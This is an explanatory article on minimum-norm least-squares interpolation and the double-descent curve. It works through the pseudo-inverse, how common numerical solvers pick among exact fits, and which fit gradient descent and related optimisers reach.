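# Minimum-Norm Least-Squares Interpolation and the Second Descent of Test Error

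## Linear models with more features than samples

Minimum-norm least-squares interpolation fits a linear model that has more features than training samples. Such a model can usually fit its training data exactly in infinitely many ways, and the method chooses the exact fit with the shortest weight vector. The error of such fits on new data often falls as the model grows past the size at which exact fitting becomes possible, even though textbooks long treated an exact fit to noisy data as a mistake. This fall in error is called the second descent of test error. Researchers had observed it in particular models by 1989, but it became widely known only in the late 2010s. It drew most attention in neural networks, but Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) proved in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that it also occurs in ordinary least squares.

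### The read-out and its errors

A linear read-out is a layer of trained weights that outputs a weighted sum of fixed features. A feature is any number computed from the input by a rule that training doesn't change. If the input is a single number t, the features might be 1, t and t², and the prediction is then w₁ + w₂t + w₃t². This prediction is nonlinear in t, but the method only requires it to be linear in the weights. The features can also come from a neural network layer. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) used a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so only the read-out is trained.

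Let n be the number of training samples and p the number of features. The n × p feature matrix X has one row for each sample. The vector y holds the n targets and the vector w holds the p weights, so the model's predictions on the training set are the entries of Xw. Entry (i, j) of the n × n matrix K = XXᵀ is the inner product of the feature vectors of samples i and j, a rough measure of their similarity.

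Training error is the average squared difference between predictions and targets over the training set, ‖Xw − y‖²/n. Test error is the expected squared difference on a new input and target drawn from the same distribution. Training can minimise only the training error, because the full distribution is unknown. Estimating the test error requires data that was not used for fitting.

No model can eliminate the part of the test error that comes from noise in the test targets. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021) describe the standard set-up in full in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*. Each target is a true function of the input plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Even the true function would therefore have an average squared error of σ², which is called the irreducible noise. Some authors leave it out and measure the error against the noiseless value, which lowers the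 test-error curve by σ² everywhere without changing its shape. The training targets contain noise too, so a model that matches them exactly also fits the noise.

### Counting equations

Interpolation means fitting every training target exactly, so the training error is zero. For a linear read-out, this means solving Xw = y, a system of n equations in p unknowns.

When p is smaller than n, there are more equations than unknowns, and if the targets are noisy, the equations almost never have an exact solution. Least squares then finds the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors, which are unique as long as no feature is a linear combination of the others. When p equals n, there is generally one exact solution. When p is larger than n, the model is overparameterised, and if one exact solution exists then infinitely many do. These solutions form a flat set of dimension p − n, which is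 a line when p − n is 1 and a plane when it is 2.

This count relies on the rows of X being linearly independent, which means that no sample's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others. If two samples have identical features but different targets, for example, no choice of weights can fit both. When the rows are linearly independent, an exact fit exists for any targets, even pure noise. The rows are usually linearly independent once p reaches n, and Dar and colleagues note that this holds with probability one when they are independent draws from a non-degenerate Gaussian distribution. It can fail in real tables that contain repeated records.

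The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which an exact fit is possible. For least squares with generic features, it lies at p = n. A read-out with several outputs, such as one for each digit from 0 to 9, has the same threshold because each output has its own p weights and n equations. If model size is instead measured by the total number of weights, the threshold is n times the number of outputs. Belkin and colleagues observed it near this value in networks with all layers trained.

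A model with spare parameters may still not fit its training data exactly. Dar and colleagues call a model "overparameterised" only if training brings it to an exact or nearly exact fit. They therefore do not count the pretraining of large language models as a standard case, because these models often pass over their data only once or a few times and need not reach a loss near zero. A linear read-out fitted by least squares without a penalty fits its training data exactly if p > n and the rows of the feature matrix are linearly independent.

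Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a toy case with two weights and the single equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. We can picture this as fitting a straight line w₁ + w₂t, with features 1 and t, to one training point at t = 2 whose target is 1. Every non-vertical line through that point is an exact fit, including the flat line w = (1, 0) and the line through the origin, w = (0, 1/2). The exact fit with the shortest weight vector is w = (1/5, 2/5). All three lines predict 1 at t = 2, but at t = 0 they predict 1, 0 and 1/5.

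### Directions that the training data fix, and directions they leave free

Two subspaces describe the geometry of the disagreement at t = 0, whatever the number of weights. The row space of X is the set of all weighted sums of its rows, which are the training samples. The null space is the set of all weight changes v with Xv = 0, which leave every training prediction unchanged. The two spaces are perpendicular, and any weight vector is the sum of one part from each. If the rows are linearly independent and p > n, the row space has n dimensions and the null space has p − n.

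In the toy case, the row space consists of the multiples of (1, 2) and the null space of the multiples of (2, −1). Adding a multiple of (2, −1) to the weights rotates the line about the training point. Zhao stresses that all exact fits have the same row-space part, here (1/5, 2/5), and differ only in their null-space part.

The feature vector of a new input also splits into a row-space part and a null-space part. All exact fits make the same prediction if the vector lies entirely in the row space, but their predictions can differ by any amount if its null-space part is nonzero, because the training equations don't constrain the null-space part of w. When p is much larger than n, most of a typical new input may lie in the null space.

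The row space contains the directions the samples cover, and the singular values of X measure how well the samples cover them. Any matrix X acts on a vector by rotating it, stretching it by a separate factor along each of several perpendicular axes, and rotating it again (either rotation may include a reflection). These stretch factors are the singular values. A factor of zero marks a null-space direction. A small but non-zero factor marks a direction in which the training samples barely vary, so moving the weights far along it hardly changes the training predictions. Fitting a target that depends on such a direction therefore requires very large weights. The squares of the non-zero singular values are also the non-zero eigenvalues of K, so either matrix can be used to detect small singular values.

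### Bias, variance and the two curves

For squared error, the expected test error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance and the irreducible noise. Bias is error from signal that the fit misses, even after averaging over many repetitions of the noise. Variance is error from the fit's sensitivity to the noise in the training set. In defining these terms, Zhao holds X fixed and averages over the noise alone, while Dar and colleagues also average over fresh draws of X. Under the broader average, part of the variance comes from the signal, since each new X has a different row space and captures a different part of the signal. Two papers can therefore divide the same total error differently between bias and variance.

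The classical account of model size uses these two terms. With few features the model cannot follow the true function, and the bias is large. Further features lower the bias but give the noise more ways to influence the fit, and the variance rises. The test error, plotted against p, has the shape of a U, and the modeller's task is to find the bottom, which Belkin and colleagues call the "sweet spot". A model with zero training error lies far up the right-hand side. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, says that such a model "will typically generalize poorly". (Trevor Hastie, one of its three authors, is also the first author of the 2019 paper that proved the second descent for least squares.)

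Practitioners had stopped following this advice some time before theory could explain their results. Large neural networks with training error at or near zero often predicted well, even when some of their training labels were wrong. Belkin and colleagues proposed a single curve, which they named "double descent", to describe both the classical behavior and these results. To the left of the interpolation threshold, test error follows the classical U. It peaks at the threshold, where X tends to have singular values close to zero and the exact fit magnifies noise. To the right of the threshold, training error stays at zero while test error falls again.

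*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by fitting polynomial features to a target made of a straight line plus a fast cosine wave. With very few features, the model misses the wave altogether. As p approaches n, the fitted curve passes through or close to every training point but wiggles sharply in between, and a different sample would produce different wiggles. With p well above n, the curve still passes through every point but wiggles less, because the minimum-norm fit keeps the weights small.

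None of this contradicts the split into bias and variance. What fails is the assumption that variance must go on rising with p.

Double descent is common but not universal, and how far the second descent goes depends on the data. Belkin and colleagues found that it typically ends below the sweet spot, but Dar and colleagues show linear simulations with both outcomes. In one, the lowest test error lies deep in the overparameterised range. In another, where most of the signal lies outside the directions in which the features vary most, the error descends twice but is lowest to the left of the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that some combinations of model and data have one descent, or three or more. *Double descent* usually refers to a plot of test error against the number of parameters, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions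 that this count may be a poor measure of complexity for non-linear models. According to the same paper, the effect should not be expected under ordinary training practices such as early stopping, which may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it.

The second descent can be understood without a neural network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) plots the curve for a linear model next to that of a deep image classifier, as evidence that the effect is not unique to deep learning. The linear model also has the advantage that its exact fits can be described explicitly.

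### What selects one exact fit

Past the threshold, training error can't be used to choose between exact fits, because it is zero for all of them. This problem extends beyond least squares. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) observes that random forests, nearest-neighbour rules and other interpolating learners can all have zero training error but very different test errors. The amount of memorised noise doesn't distinguish them either, because Nikolaou proves that every interpolating classifier retains the same quantity of information about the noise in its training labels.

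The choice among exact fits must therefore depend on something other than the training error. It can follow an explicit rule, such as taking the shortest weight vector, which the pseudo-inverse of X gives directly, or it can be a side effect of the training algorithm. Belkin and colleagues chose the shortest vector once p exceeded n, and they credit this rule with the second descent. Adding features creates more exact fits to choose from, so the shortest one tends to be shorter. In their models, short weight vectors correspond to smooth functions, which suit many real problems.

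In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) also emphasise the selection rule, but they find double descent less surprising. Up to p = n, each new feature adds a dimension for least squares to fit. Beyond that, the minimum-norm fit always uses n dimensions, and additional features only change which ones. In their view, the curve turns at the threshold because the procedure changes there, and plotting both halves against a single parameter count hides this change. The classical U-shaped curve would still hold if the horizontal axis used a suitable measure of complexity.

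Both accounts assume that a good fit is selected, which exact fitting alone does not guarantee. It is easy to construct exact fits that predict badly however many features one adds. Dar and colleagues cite classic experiments in which even the shortest fit fails catastrophically to reconstruct a signal. A preference for short weights is thus at best part of the explanation, and the rest must come from how the features and the signal are arranged.

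In *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026) examine whether double descent occurs at all when polynomials in one variable are fitted with minimum-norm coefficients. They compare three families of polynomials (monomial, Chebyshev and Legendre). Up to any given degree, the three families can express the same functions, so they allow the same exact fits to the data. They differ in which of those fits has the smallest coefficient norm, so any difference in test error between them is due only to which fit is selected.

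## Computing the minimum-norm fit with the pseudo-inverse

The exact fit with the shortest weight vector is w = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose inverse, or pseudo-inverse, of the feature matrix X. E. H. Moore described it in 1920, Arne Bjerhammar independently in 1951, and Roger Penrose in 1955. Every matrix, whatever its shape, has exactly one pseudo-inverse.

### Definition and a small example

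The definition starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes X as a sum with one term for each non-zero singular value:

X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The vectors v₁, …, vᵣ have length 1, are perpendicular to each other and span the row space. The vectors u₁, …, uᵣ also have length 1 and are perpendicular, but they have one entry per sample. If the weights move one unit along vₖ, the training predictions move by sₖ along uₖ. The pseudo-inverse reverses each of these steps:

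X⁺ = (1/s₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + (1/s₂)v₂u₂ᵀ + … + (1/sᵣ)vᵣuᵣᵀ

To compute X⁺y, we take the component of y along each uₖ, divide it by sₖ and use the result as the weight along vₖ. For an invertible square matrix, X⁺ is the ordinary inverse.

Suppose there is one training sample, x = (3, 1), with target 1. The matrix X has a single row, and its only singular value is the length of that row, √10. With u₁ = 1 and v₁ = (3, 1)/√10, the formula gives w = (3, 1)/10 = (0.3, 0.1). This is an exact fit, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. The weights (1/3, 0) also fit exactly, but their length is 0.333, compared with 0.316 for (0.3, 0.1).

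### Why it is the shortest

Let w be any exact fit, and split it into a row-space part r and a null-space part v. Since Xv = 0, we have Xr = Xw = y, so r is an exact fit by itself. No other vector in the row space fits exactly, because the difference between two such vectors would lie in both the row space and the null space, and only the zero vector does. Every exact fit therefore has the same r. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

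‖w‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖v‖² ≥ ‖r‖²,

with equality only when v = 0. The shortest exact fit is r. The vector X⁺y is a weighted sum of the vₖ, so it lies in the row space, and it fits exactly whenever an exact fit exists. It must therefore be r.

In the example, (1/3, 0) is (0.3, 0.1) plus the null-space vector (1/30, −1/10). The squared lengths of the two vectors in this sum are 1/10 and 1/90, which add up to 1/9, the squared length of (1/3, 0).

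If no exact fit exists, the same argument applies to the weight vectors that minimize the squared error. These vectors all make the same training predictions, and X⁺y has the smallest norm among them.

### A formula without singular values

Since the minimum-norm fit lies in the row space, it is a weighted sum of the training samples, w = Xᵀa, with one coefficient in a for each sample. Substituting this into Xw = y gives XXᵀa = y. If the rows of X are linearly independent, K = XXᵀ has an inverse, and

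w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The documentation for Stata's *lssolve( )* gives this formula for matrices with fewer rows than columns, with the pseudo-inverse replacing the inverse if the rows are dependent. The system has n unknowns, however large p is. The prediction for a new input x is the sum of aᵢ times the inner product of x with training sample i, so it can be computed without forming w. The squared length of the weights is yᵀK⁻¹y, which is 1/10 in the example.

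Ridge regression approaches the same fit as its penalty goes to zero. It adds λ‖w‖² to the squared training error, which makes the best weights unique for any positive λ. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, writes the ridge fit in singular-value form, which is X⁺y with each factor 1/sₖ replaced by sₖ/(sₖ² + λ). As λ goes to zero, this factor goes to 1/sₖ and the ridge fit goes to the minimum-norm fit, which is therefore also called "ridgeless". In the example, the ridge weights are (3, 1)/(10 + λ). The prediction at the training point is 0.909 for λ = 1 and 0.999 for λ = 0.01, and it reaches 1 only in the limit. Setting λ = 0 in the usual ridge formula, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, doesn't work when p > n because XᵀX has no inverse.

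### What common solvers return

Every exact fit has zero squared error, so the result depends on the solver or training procedure. Gradient descent, for example, reaches a fit that depends on its starting weights. A function with "least squares" in its name may return any of these fits, so it is worth checking which one it returns.

The usual Python functions return the minimum-norm solution. NumPy documents that `numpy.linalg.lstsq` returns the solution with the smallest norm when several minimise the squared error. SciPy documents only that its own `lstsq` minimises the squared error, but the function calls one of three routines from the linear-algebra library LAPACK (gelsd, the default, gelsy or gelss), and according to LAPACK's *Linear Least Squares (LLS) Problems* all three compute the minimum-norm solution. For dense data, scikit-learn's *LinearRegression* calls SciPy's `lstsq`, so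 it behaves the same way. For sparse data it uses an iterative solver, lsqr, with a default tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and the training error may then stop slightly above zero.

MathWorks' *mldivide* warns that the answer from backslash, MATLAB's standard operator for solving linear systems, may not have minimum norm, and recommends `lsqminnorm` or `pinv` instead. MathWorks' *Solving Commodious Linear Systems* (2021) works through the backslash algorithm on a random system of 3 equations in 10 unknowns. Backslash first reorders the columns of the matrix, starting with the longest. Each subsequent column is the one with the most left over once its overlap with the columns already chosen is removed. Backslash then solves for the first three weights in this order and sets the other seven to zero. The result fits exactly and has length 0.62, while the pseudo-inverse fit has ten non-zero weights and length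 0.41.

A fit with many zero weights is valid and may be the better choice if only a few features matter, but theorems about the minimum-norm fit don't apply to it. Backslash also isn't guaranteed to return the fit with the fewest non-zero weights, since finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard.

R's `lm` also sets some coefficients to zero, in effect. According to the R Project's *Fitting Linear Models*, it fits only by QR decomposition and accepts singular problems by default. In the mailing-list thread *singular.ok in lm*, the statistician Brian Ripley was asked whether R uses a generalised inverse for such problems, and he answered that it uses pivoting. R moves a column to the end only if it is almost a weighted sum of earlier columns. It then reports that column's coefficient as NA and leaves the column out of predictions.

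Once p exceeds n, `lm` in R typically uses the first n columns and ignores the rest, so adding features doesn't change the fit. In a plot against p, the test error therefore rises to its peak at p = n and then stays flat. To see a second descent, an R user has to compute the pseudo-inverse, for example with `ginv` from the MASS package.

The table applies these rules to the sample (3, 1) with target 1 and no intercept. Here ε is machine precision, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. The last column gives the cutoff, as a fraction of the largest singular value, below which the solver treats a singular value as zero.

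| Solver | Weights | Default cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy `lstsq` | (0.3, 0.1) | max(n, p) · ε |
| NumPy `pinv` | (0.3, 0.1) | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| SciPy `pinv` | (0.3, 0.1) | max(n, p) · ε |
| MATLAB `pinv` | (0.3, 0.1) | about max(n, p) · ε |
| MATLAB `lsqminnorm` | (0.3, 0.1) | set from a QR decomposition |
| MATLAB backslash | (1/3, 0) | set from a QR decomposition |
| R `lm` | (1/3, NA) | 10⁻⁷, applied to columns |

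### The cut-off as a hidden regulariser

Rounding errors turn singular values that should be zero into tiny positive numbers, and the pseudo-inverse would divide by them. Solvers therefore set singular values below a cut-off to zero. Dropping sₖ removes the component of y along uₖ from the training predictions, so the fit is no longer exact unless that component was already zero. A cut-off keeps each component whole or removes it, whereas a ridge penalty shrinks all of them, most strongly those with small singular values.

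An example in MathWorks' *lsqminnorm* documentation shows how much the solution can depend on the tolerance. The matrix is 200 × 100 but has only five non-zero singular values, and the minimum-norm solution has length 0.17. Adding random noise of size 10⁻¹² to the matrix raises the length to 1.1 × 10⁸. The residual falls from 0.0014 to 0.0010, so the useless solution looks better if judged by training error. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ brings the length back to 0.17.

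Iterative solvers can have the same effect without an explicit cut-off. Michael's and Christian's Blog's *Least Squares Minimal Norm Solution* compares solvers on a 10 × 5 matrix whose smallest singular value is 10⁻¹⁰. LAPACK's direct solvers treat this value as nonzero and return weights of length 6.6 × 10¹⁰. The iterative solvers lsqr and lsmr, at their default accuracy, stop at weights of length 0.51, which would be the solution if the smallest singular value were exactly zero. Their residual is 6.96, against 2.20 for the exact solution. As the post points out, they fail to minimise the squared error, but someone who wants to predict new data may well prefer the short weights.

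The default cut-off varies widely between libraries. pracma's *Pseudoinverse or Generalized Inverse*, for R, uses ε^(2/3), or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and NVIDIA's *cupynumeric.linalg.pinv* uses 10⁻⁵. NVIDIA's function also rejects matrices with fewer rows than columns, but one can pass it Xᵀ and transpose the result, since (Xᵀ)⁺ is the transpose of X⁺. The default in SciPy's `pinv` depends on the number format, because it uses the machine precision of the input matrix, which is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision. With 10,000 features, the single-precision cut-off is 0.0012 times the largest singular value, which is enough to remove real directions in many data sets.

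The choice of cut-off matters most near p = n, where X tends to have very small singular values. Two people running ridgeless regression on the same data can get test-error peaks of different heights there if they use different cut-offs or number formats. Papers should therefore report both with any test-error curve.

### Duplicate samples, intercepts and several outputs

If a training set contains the same sample twice, two rows of X are equal and K has no inverse, but the pseudo-inverse still gives a solution. When the two targets agree, the copy adds no new equation, so an exact fit doesn't change. When they conflict, no exact fit exists, and the pseudo-inverse gives a least-squares fit instead. For the sample (3, 1) with targets 0 and 2, it gives the weights (0.3, 0.1), which predict the average target, 1.

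Near-duplicates are more dangerous because they can produce very large weights. If the samples are (3, 1) and (3, 1.001), still with targets 0 and 2, the exact fit has weights of about (−667, 2000). A relative cut-off of 10⁻³ would remove the small singular value that causes this and return roughly (0.3, 0.1). Exact duplicates can cause similar trouble when rounding leaves a tiny singular value in place of zero. Since version 1.6, scikit-learn has set SciPy's cut-off explicitly for dense data. Its developers found that this restores the expected match between repeating a sample and increasing its sample weight.

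The minimum-norm fit also depends on whether the intercept counts towards the length of the weights. Adding a column of ones to X treats the intercept as an ordinary weight. The sample becomes (1, 3, 1), and the minimum-norm fit has intercept 1/11 and weights (3/11, 1/11). The alternative is to leave the intercept out of the length by subtracting the training means from the features and targets, fitting without an intercept and adding the means back. This is scikit-learn's default. With a single sample, centring makes the features and target zero, so the weights are (0, 0) and the intercept is 1. R's `lm` also includes an intercept by default, and here it gives 1 for the intercept and NA for both weights.

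Centring makes the rows add up to zero, so they are linearly dependent and K computed from them has no inverse. The formula then needs the pseudo-inverse of K in place of K⁻¹. A free intercept also acts as one extra feature, so exact fitting generally becomes possible at p = n − 1.

The same pseudo-inverse works for several outputs. If Y has one column of targets for each output, the weights are X⁺Y, and each column of weights is the minimum-norm fit to its own targets. LAPACK and R both fit the columns separately. The slowest part of the computation depends only on X, so doing it once saves time. In a timing test in MathWorks' *Systems of Linear Equations*, 100 solves with the same 1000 × 1000 sparse matrix took 9.0 seconds when MATLAB factorised the matrix each time, and 0.37 seconds when it reused one factorisation.

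### Cost

Computing the pseudo-inverse through the singular value decomposition takes a number of operations proportional to np · min(n, p), where n is the number of samples and p is the number of features. Flopscope, a tool for counting operations, uses this figure. When p > n, the number of operations is proportional to n²p, which is 10¹⁰ for 1,000 samples and 10,000 features. It therefore grows linearly with the number of features and quadratically with the number of samples.

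There is usually no need to form X⁺. MathWorks' *pinv* recommends `lsqminnorm` for most uses because it applies a factorisation that needs less computation directly to the targets. Solving Ka = y is also fast, and K has only a million entries in this example, compared with a hundred million in XᵀX. However, this method is less accurate because the eigenvalues of K are the squares of the singular values of X. If the smallest singular value is 10⁻⁸ of the largest, the ratio in K is 10⁻¹⁶, which double precision cannot resolve. A QR decomposition of Xᵀ avoids the squaring. It gives Xᵀ = QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space of X, and w = Q(Rᵀ)⁻¹y. In the MathWorks forum thread *Backslash does not provided the solution with the smallest 2-norm* (2022), a contributor lists this among four ways to get the least-norm solution.

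The normal equations, XᵀXw = Xᵀy, work poorly when p > n because XᵀX is singular. Michael's and Christian's Blog applied them to a singular 10 × 5 system. The solution minimized the squared error, but its weight vector had length 0.99, while the shortest minimizer had length 0.51. Adding 10⁻¹⁰ to every target changed the first weight from −0.08 to −0.12.

### Checking the result

Three quick calculations show whether a weight vector really is the minimum-norm exact fit.

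- **Training residual.** ‖Xw − y‖ should be tiny compared with ‖y‖. It has to be computed by hand in NumPy, because the residuals that `lstsq` returns are an empty array whenever p ≥ n. A larger value means that the targets conflict, that the cut-off removed something or that an iterative solver stopped early.
- **Weight length.** ‖w‖² should equal yᵀK⁻¹y, or the squared length of the fit from a second solver known to return the shortest.
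- **Null-space part.** The vector w − X⁺Xw should be zero up to rounding. It is what remains of w after subtracting its row-space part.

The residual and the null-space part detect different faults. A fit with a high cut-off has no null-space part but misses some targets, while a fit from backslash or `lm` matches the targets but generally has a null-space part. In the example, the weights (1/3, 0) give zero residual, but their squared length is 1/9 instead of the minimum 1/10, and their null-space part is (1/30, −1/10).

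## Checking which exact fit gradient descent reaches

Neural-network libraries usually train a linear read-out by gradient descent instead of calling a least-squares solver. Gradient descent starts from initial weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest. If the weights start at zero, it converges to X⁺y, the pseudo-inverse fit. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) traces this result to a 1996 work by Engl and colleagues. Researchers call a training algorithm's influence on the choice of fit its *implicit bias*. Random starting weights, weight decay or a different optimiser can each lead to a different fit.

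### Why descent from zero ends at the pseudo-inverse fit

The loss is ½‖Xw − y‖², where the half only simplifies the derivative. Its gradient, Xᵀ(Xw − y), is a sum of the training samples, each weighted by its current prediction error. A gradient descent step of size η changes w to w − ηXᵀ(Xw − y).

If w starts at zero, it is a weighted sum of training samples after every step, so it stays in the row space of X. The row space contains only one exact fit, X⁺y, so gradient descent must converge to it if the training error goes to zero.

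For the earlier single sample (3, 1) with target 1, the gradient at w = 0 is −(3, 1), and a step of size 0.05 gives the weights (0.15, 0.05), which predict 0.5. The next step gives (0.225, 0.075), which predict 0.75. Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (0.3, 0.1) along a straight line.

The argument holds for any loss with a single finite minimum at the target, such as squared error or the Huber loss, as Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. The logistic loss used in classification has no finite minimum, and descent on it behaves differently.

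### Step size and training time

Gradient descent treats each singular direction separately. After t steps from zero, the weight along vₖ is

(uₖᵀy/sₖ) · [1 − (1 − ηsₖ²)ᵗ].

The first factor is the pseudo-inverse's weight. The bracket is the fraction of that weight that descent has reached, and it tends to 1 if ηsₖ² lies between 0 and 2. The step size must therefore be smaller than 2/s₁², where s₁ is the largest singular value. In the example s₁² is 10, so the limit is 0.2. With a step size of 0.25, the error changes sign and grows by half at every step. If the loss is the average ‖Xw − y‖²/n, the limit becomes n/s₁².

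Gradient descent fits the directions with small singular values last. Moving the weights along such a direction barely changes the predictions, so the gradient along it is small, and a move of a given size corrects little of the error. Each effect contributes a factor of sₖ, so the time needed is proportional to 1/sₖ². With step size η = 1/s₁², it takes about 46,000 steps to remove 99% of the error along a direction whose singular value is a hundredth of the largest.

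The near-duplicate samples (3, 1) and (3, 1.001), whose exact fit has weights of about (−667, 2000), are an extreme case. With a step size of 0.05, descent from zero fits the average target almost at once, but after 1,000 steps the weights are only (0.285, 0.145). Getting halfway to the exact fit takes about 31 million steps. The training error falls so slowly that a flat loss curve is weak evidence of convergence. Deliberately stopping while the weights are still small is called early stopping, but those weights are not the minimum-norm fit.

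*Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* (Krogh and Hertz, 1990) calculates how training time depends on the number of samples. The model learns from noiseless targets, which a fixed "teacher" weight vector generates from random features equal to +1 or −1. With α = n/p samples per feature, the slowest direction that the data determine has a time constant of 1/(√α − 1)². In the paper's units, this is 12 at α = 0.5, 380 at α = 0.9 and about 40,000 at α = 0.99. At α = 1 it is infinite, and the test error falls only in proportion to 1/√t, where t is training time. Studies often compute the pseudo-inverse instead of running gradient descent to convergence, but near p = n a real training run may be far from convergence.

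### What a non-zero start leaves behind

Gradients have no component in the null space of X, so gradient descent can't change that component of the starting weights w₀. It converges to X⁺y plus that component, which Gunasekar and colleagues describe as the exact fit closest to w₀. In the example, the start (1, 0) has the null-space component (0.1, −0.3), so descent ends at (0.4, −0.2). These weights fit exactly, but their length is 0.447, compared with 0.316 for the minimum-norm fit.

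Krogh and Hertz calculated how the starting weights affect test error when α is below 1. They scale the error so that always predicting zero gives 1. If the weights start at zero, the final error is 1 − α, because the n samples span a fraction α of the p directions, and the fit recovers the teacher's weights in those directions and leaves the others at zero. If the starting weights are random, with average squared size w₀² relative to the teacher's, the final error is (1 + w₀²)(1 − α). With w₀ = 1 and half as many samples as features, the error is 1, so a model that fits all its training data predicts no better on average than one that always outputs zero.

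Noise in the targets doesn't change this penalty. Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, consider independent Gaussian features of equal variance and exact fits displaced from the minimum-norm fit in a random null-space direction. For large n and p, the expected error against the noiseless target is

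(1 − α)‖w*‖² + d² + σ²α/(1 − α),

where w* is the true weight vector, σ² is the noise variance and d² is the expected squared distance from the minimum-norm fit. The first term is the signal that the minimum-norm fit misses, and the last is the effect of fitted noise. The displacement simply adds its own squared length. In image-classification networks, Muscarnera and colleagues varied the starting scale and found that test loss rose roughly with the cube of the weight length, so the penalty there is steeper but has the same sign.

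This result holds only if the displacement is random, since a displacement towards the true weights would lower the error. With noiseless targets and the features above, the final error is on average (1 − α)‖w₀ − w*‖², so a start close to w* gives a lower error than a start at zero. Weights from a related task may provide such a start. Most libraries initialise linear layers at random, which doesn't give a start close to w*, so the user has to set the read-out to zero explicitly.

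### Stochastic gradients, momentum and weight decay

Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a random batch of samples. That gradient is still a weighted sum of training samples, so the limit stays the same if training reaches zero error. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, prove convergence to this limit for any batch size and a small enough step, even if the algorithm clips or normalises each gradient, which changes only its length. If identical samples have conflicting targets, descent on small batches with a constant step size keeps moving within the row space without converging.

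Momentum adds a multiple of the previous step to the current one. Gunasekar and colleagues show that gradient descent started at zero reaches the same limit with heavy-ball or Nesterov momentum as without it. All steps lie in the row space, so the null-space part of a non-zero start also stays fixed. Heavy-ball momentum with coefficient β raises the upper bound on the step size to 2(1 + β)/s₁², which is 0.38 in the example for β = 0.9.

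Noise that doesn't come from the samples is more harmful. Krogh and Hertz added random noise directly to the weight updates. For α below 1, the null-space part of the weights follows a random walk, and its contribution to the test error grows in proportion to training time. This drift doesn't change the training error.

Weight decay is the one common addition that removes the null-space part. It subtracts ηλw at every step, which multiplies the null-space part by 1 − ηλ, so that part fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. But it also shrinks the row-space part, so gradient descent converges to the ridge fit with penalty λ, which doesn't fit the targets exactly. Reaching the minimum-norm fit this way requires lowering λ towards zero slowly enough for the null-space part to disappear first.

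The null-space check for solvers, w − X⁺Xw, also works for training runs. A non-zero result comes from the starting weights if it equals their null-space part. Otherwise, weight decay, outside noise or the update rule has changed it. With p > n, replacing w with X⁺Xw corrects a finished run without changing any training predictions.

### Update rules that reach other fits

Other optimisers can leave the row space even from a zero start. Mirror descent applies the gradient step to transformed weights ∇ψ(w), where ψ is a convex function chosen in advance, and then transforms back. Only the transformed weights move by sums of training samples. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that the limit is the exact fit with the smallest Bregman divergence from the start,

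ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀)ᵀ(w − w₀),

whatever the step size, provided training converges to zero error. The choice ψ(w) = ½‖w‖² gives ordinary gradient descent. The choice ψ(w) = Σ(wⱼ log wⱼ − wⱼ) gives multiplicative updates, which keep all weights positive. In the example, multiplicative updates lead from (1, 1) to (0.154, 0.537). If both weights start at 10⁻⁶, they end within 0.0001 of (1/3, 0), the non-negative exact fit with the smallest sum of weights.

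A fixed preconditioner multiplies every gradient by D⁻¹ for some positive definite matrix D. Starting from zero, gradient descent then reaches the exact fit with the smallest wᵀDw. If D is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, the weights in the example converge to (1/6, 1/2). Dividing the first feature by 3 and running ordinary gradient descent gives the same predictions, so rescaling features is a form of preconditioning. Some preconditioners do not change the limit. For example, Newton's method uses the pseudo-inverse of XᵀX, which keeps the weights in the row space, and it reaches X⁺y from zero in one step. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the limit can depend on the step size when the preconditioner varies with the weights, as in natural gradient descent.

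Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient entry. Theorists use it as a simple proxy for Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves that with one training sample, weights that start at zero and step sizes that shrink slowly to zero, sign descent reaches y · sign(x)/‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x. In the example this is (0.25, 0.25), the exact fit with the smallest maximum weight.

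This result relies on having a single sample, because every gradient is then a multiple of x and the signs of its entries can only flip together. With several samples, the signs can flip separately as the individual errors shrink. Ghane and colleagues tested an Adam-like rule on 100 samples with 200 features. It fitted the data exactly, but its limit varied with the step size and was not the exact fit that minimizes the largest change in any parameter from its starting value. Their rule behaves like sign descent while gradients are large and like gradient descent once they are small, and the step size affects where it switches. Gunasekar and colleagues had already found that steepest descent in a given norm need not reach the exact fit with the smallest value of that norm, even with infinitesimal steps.

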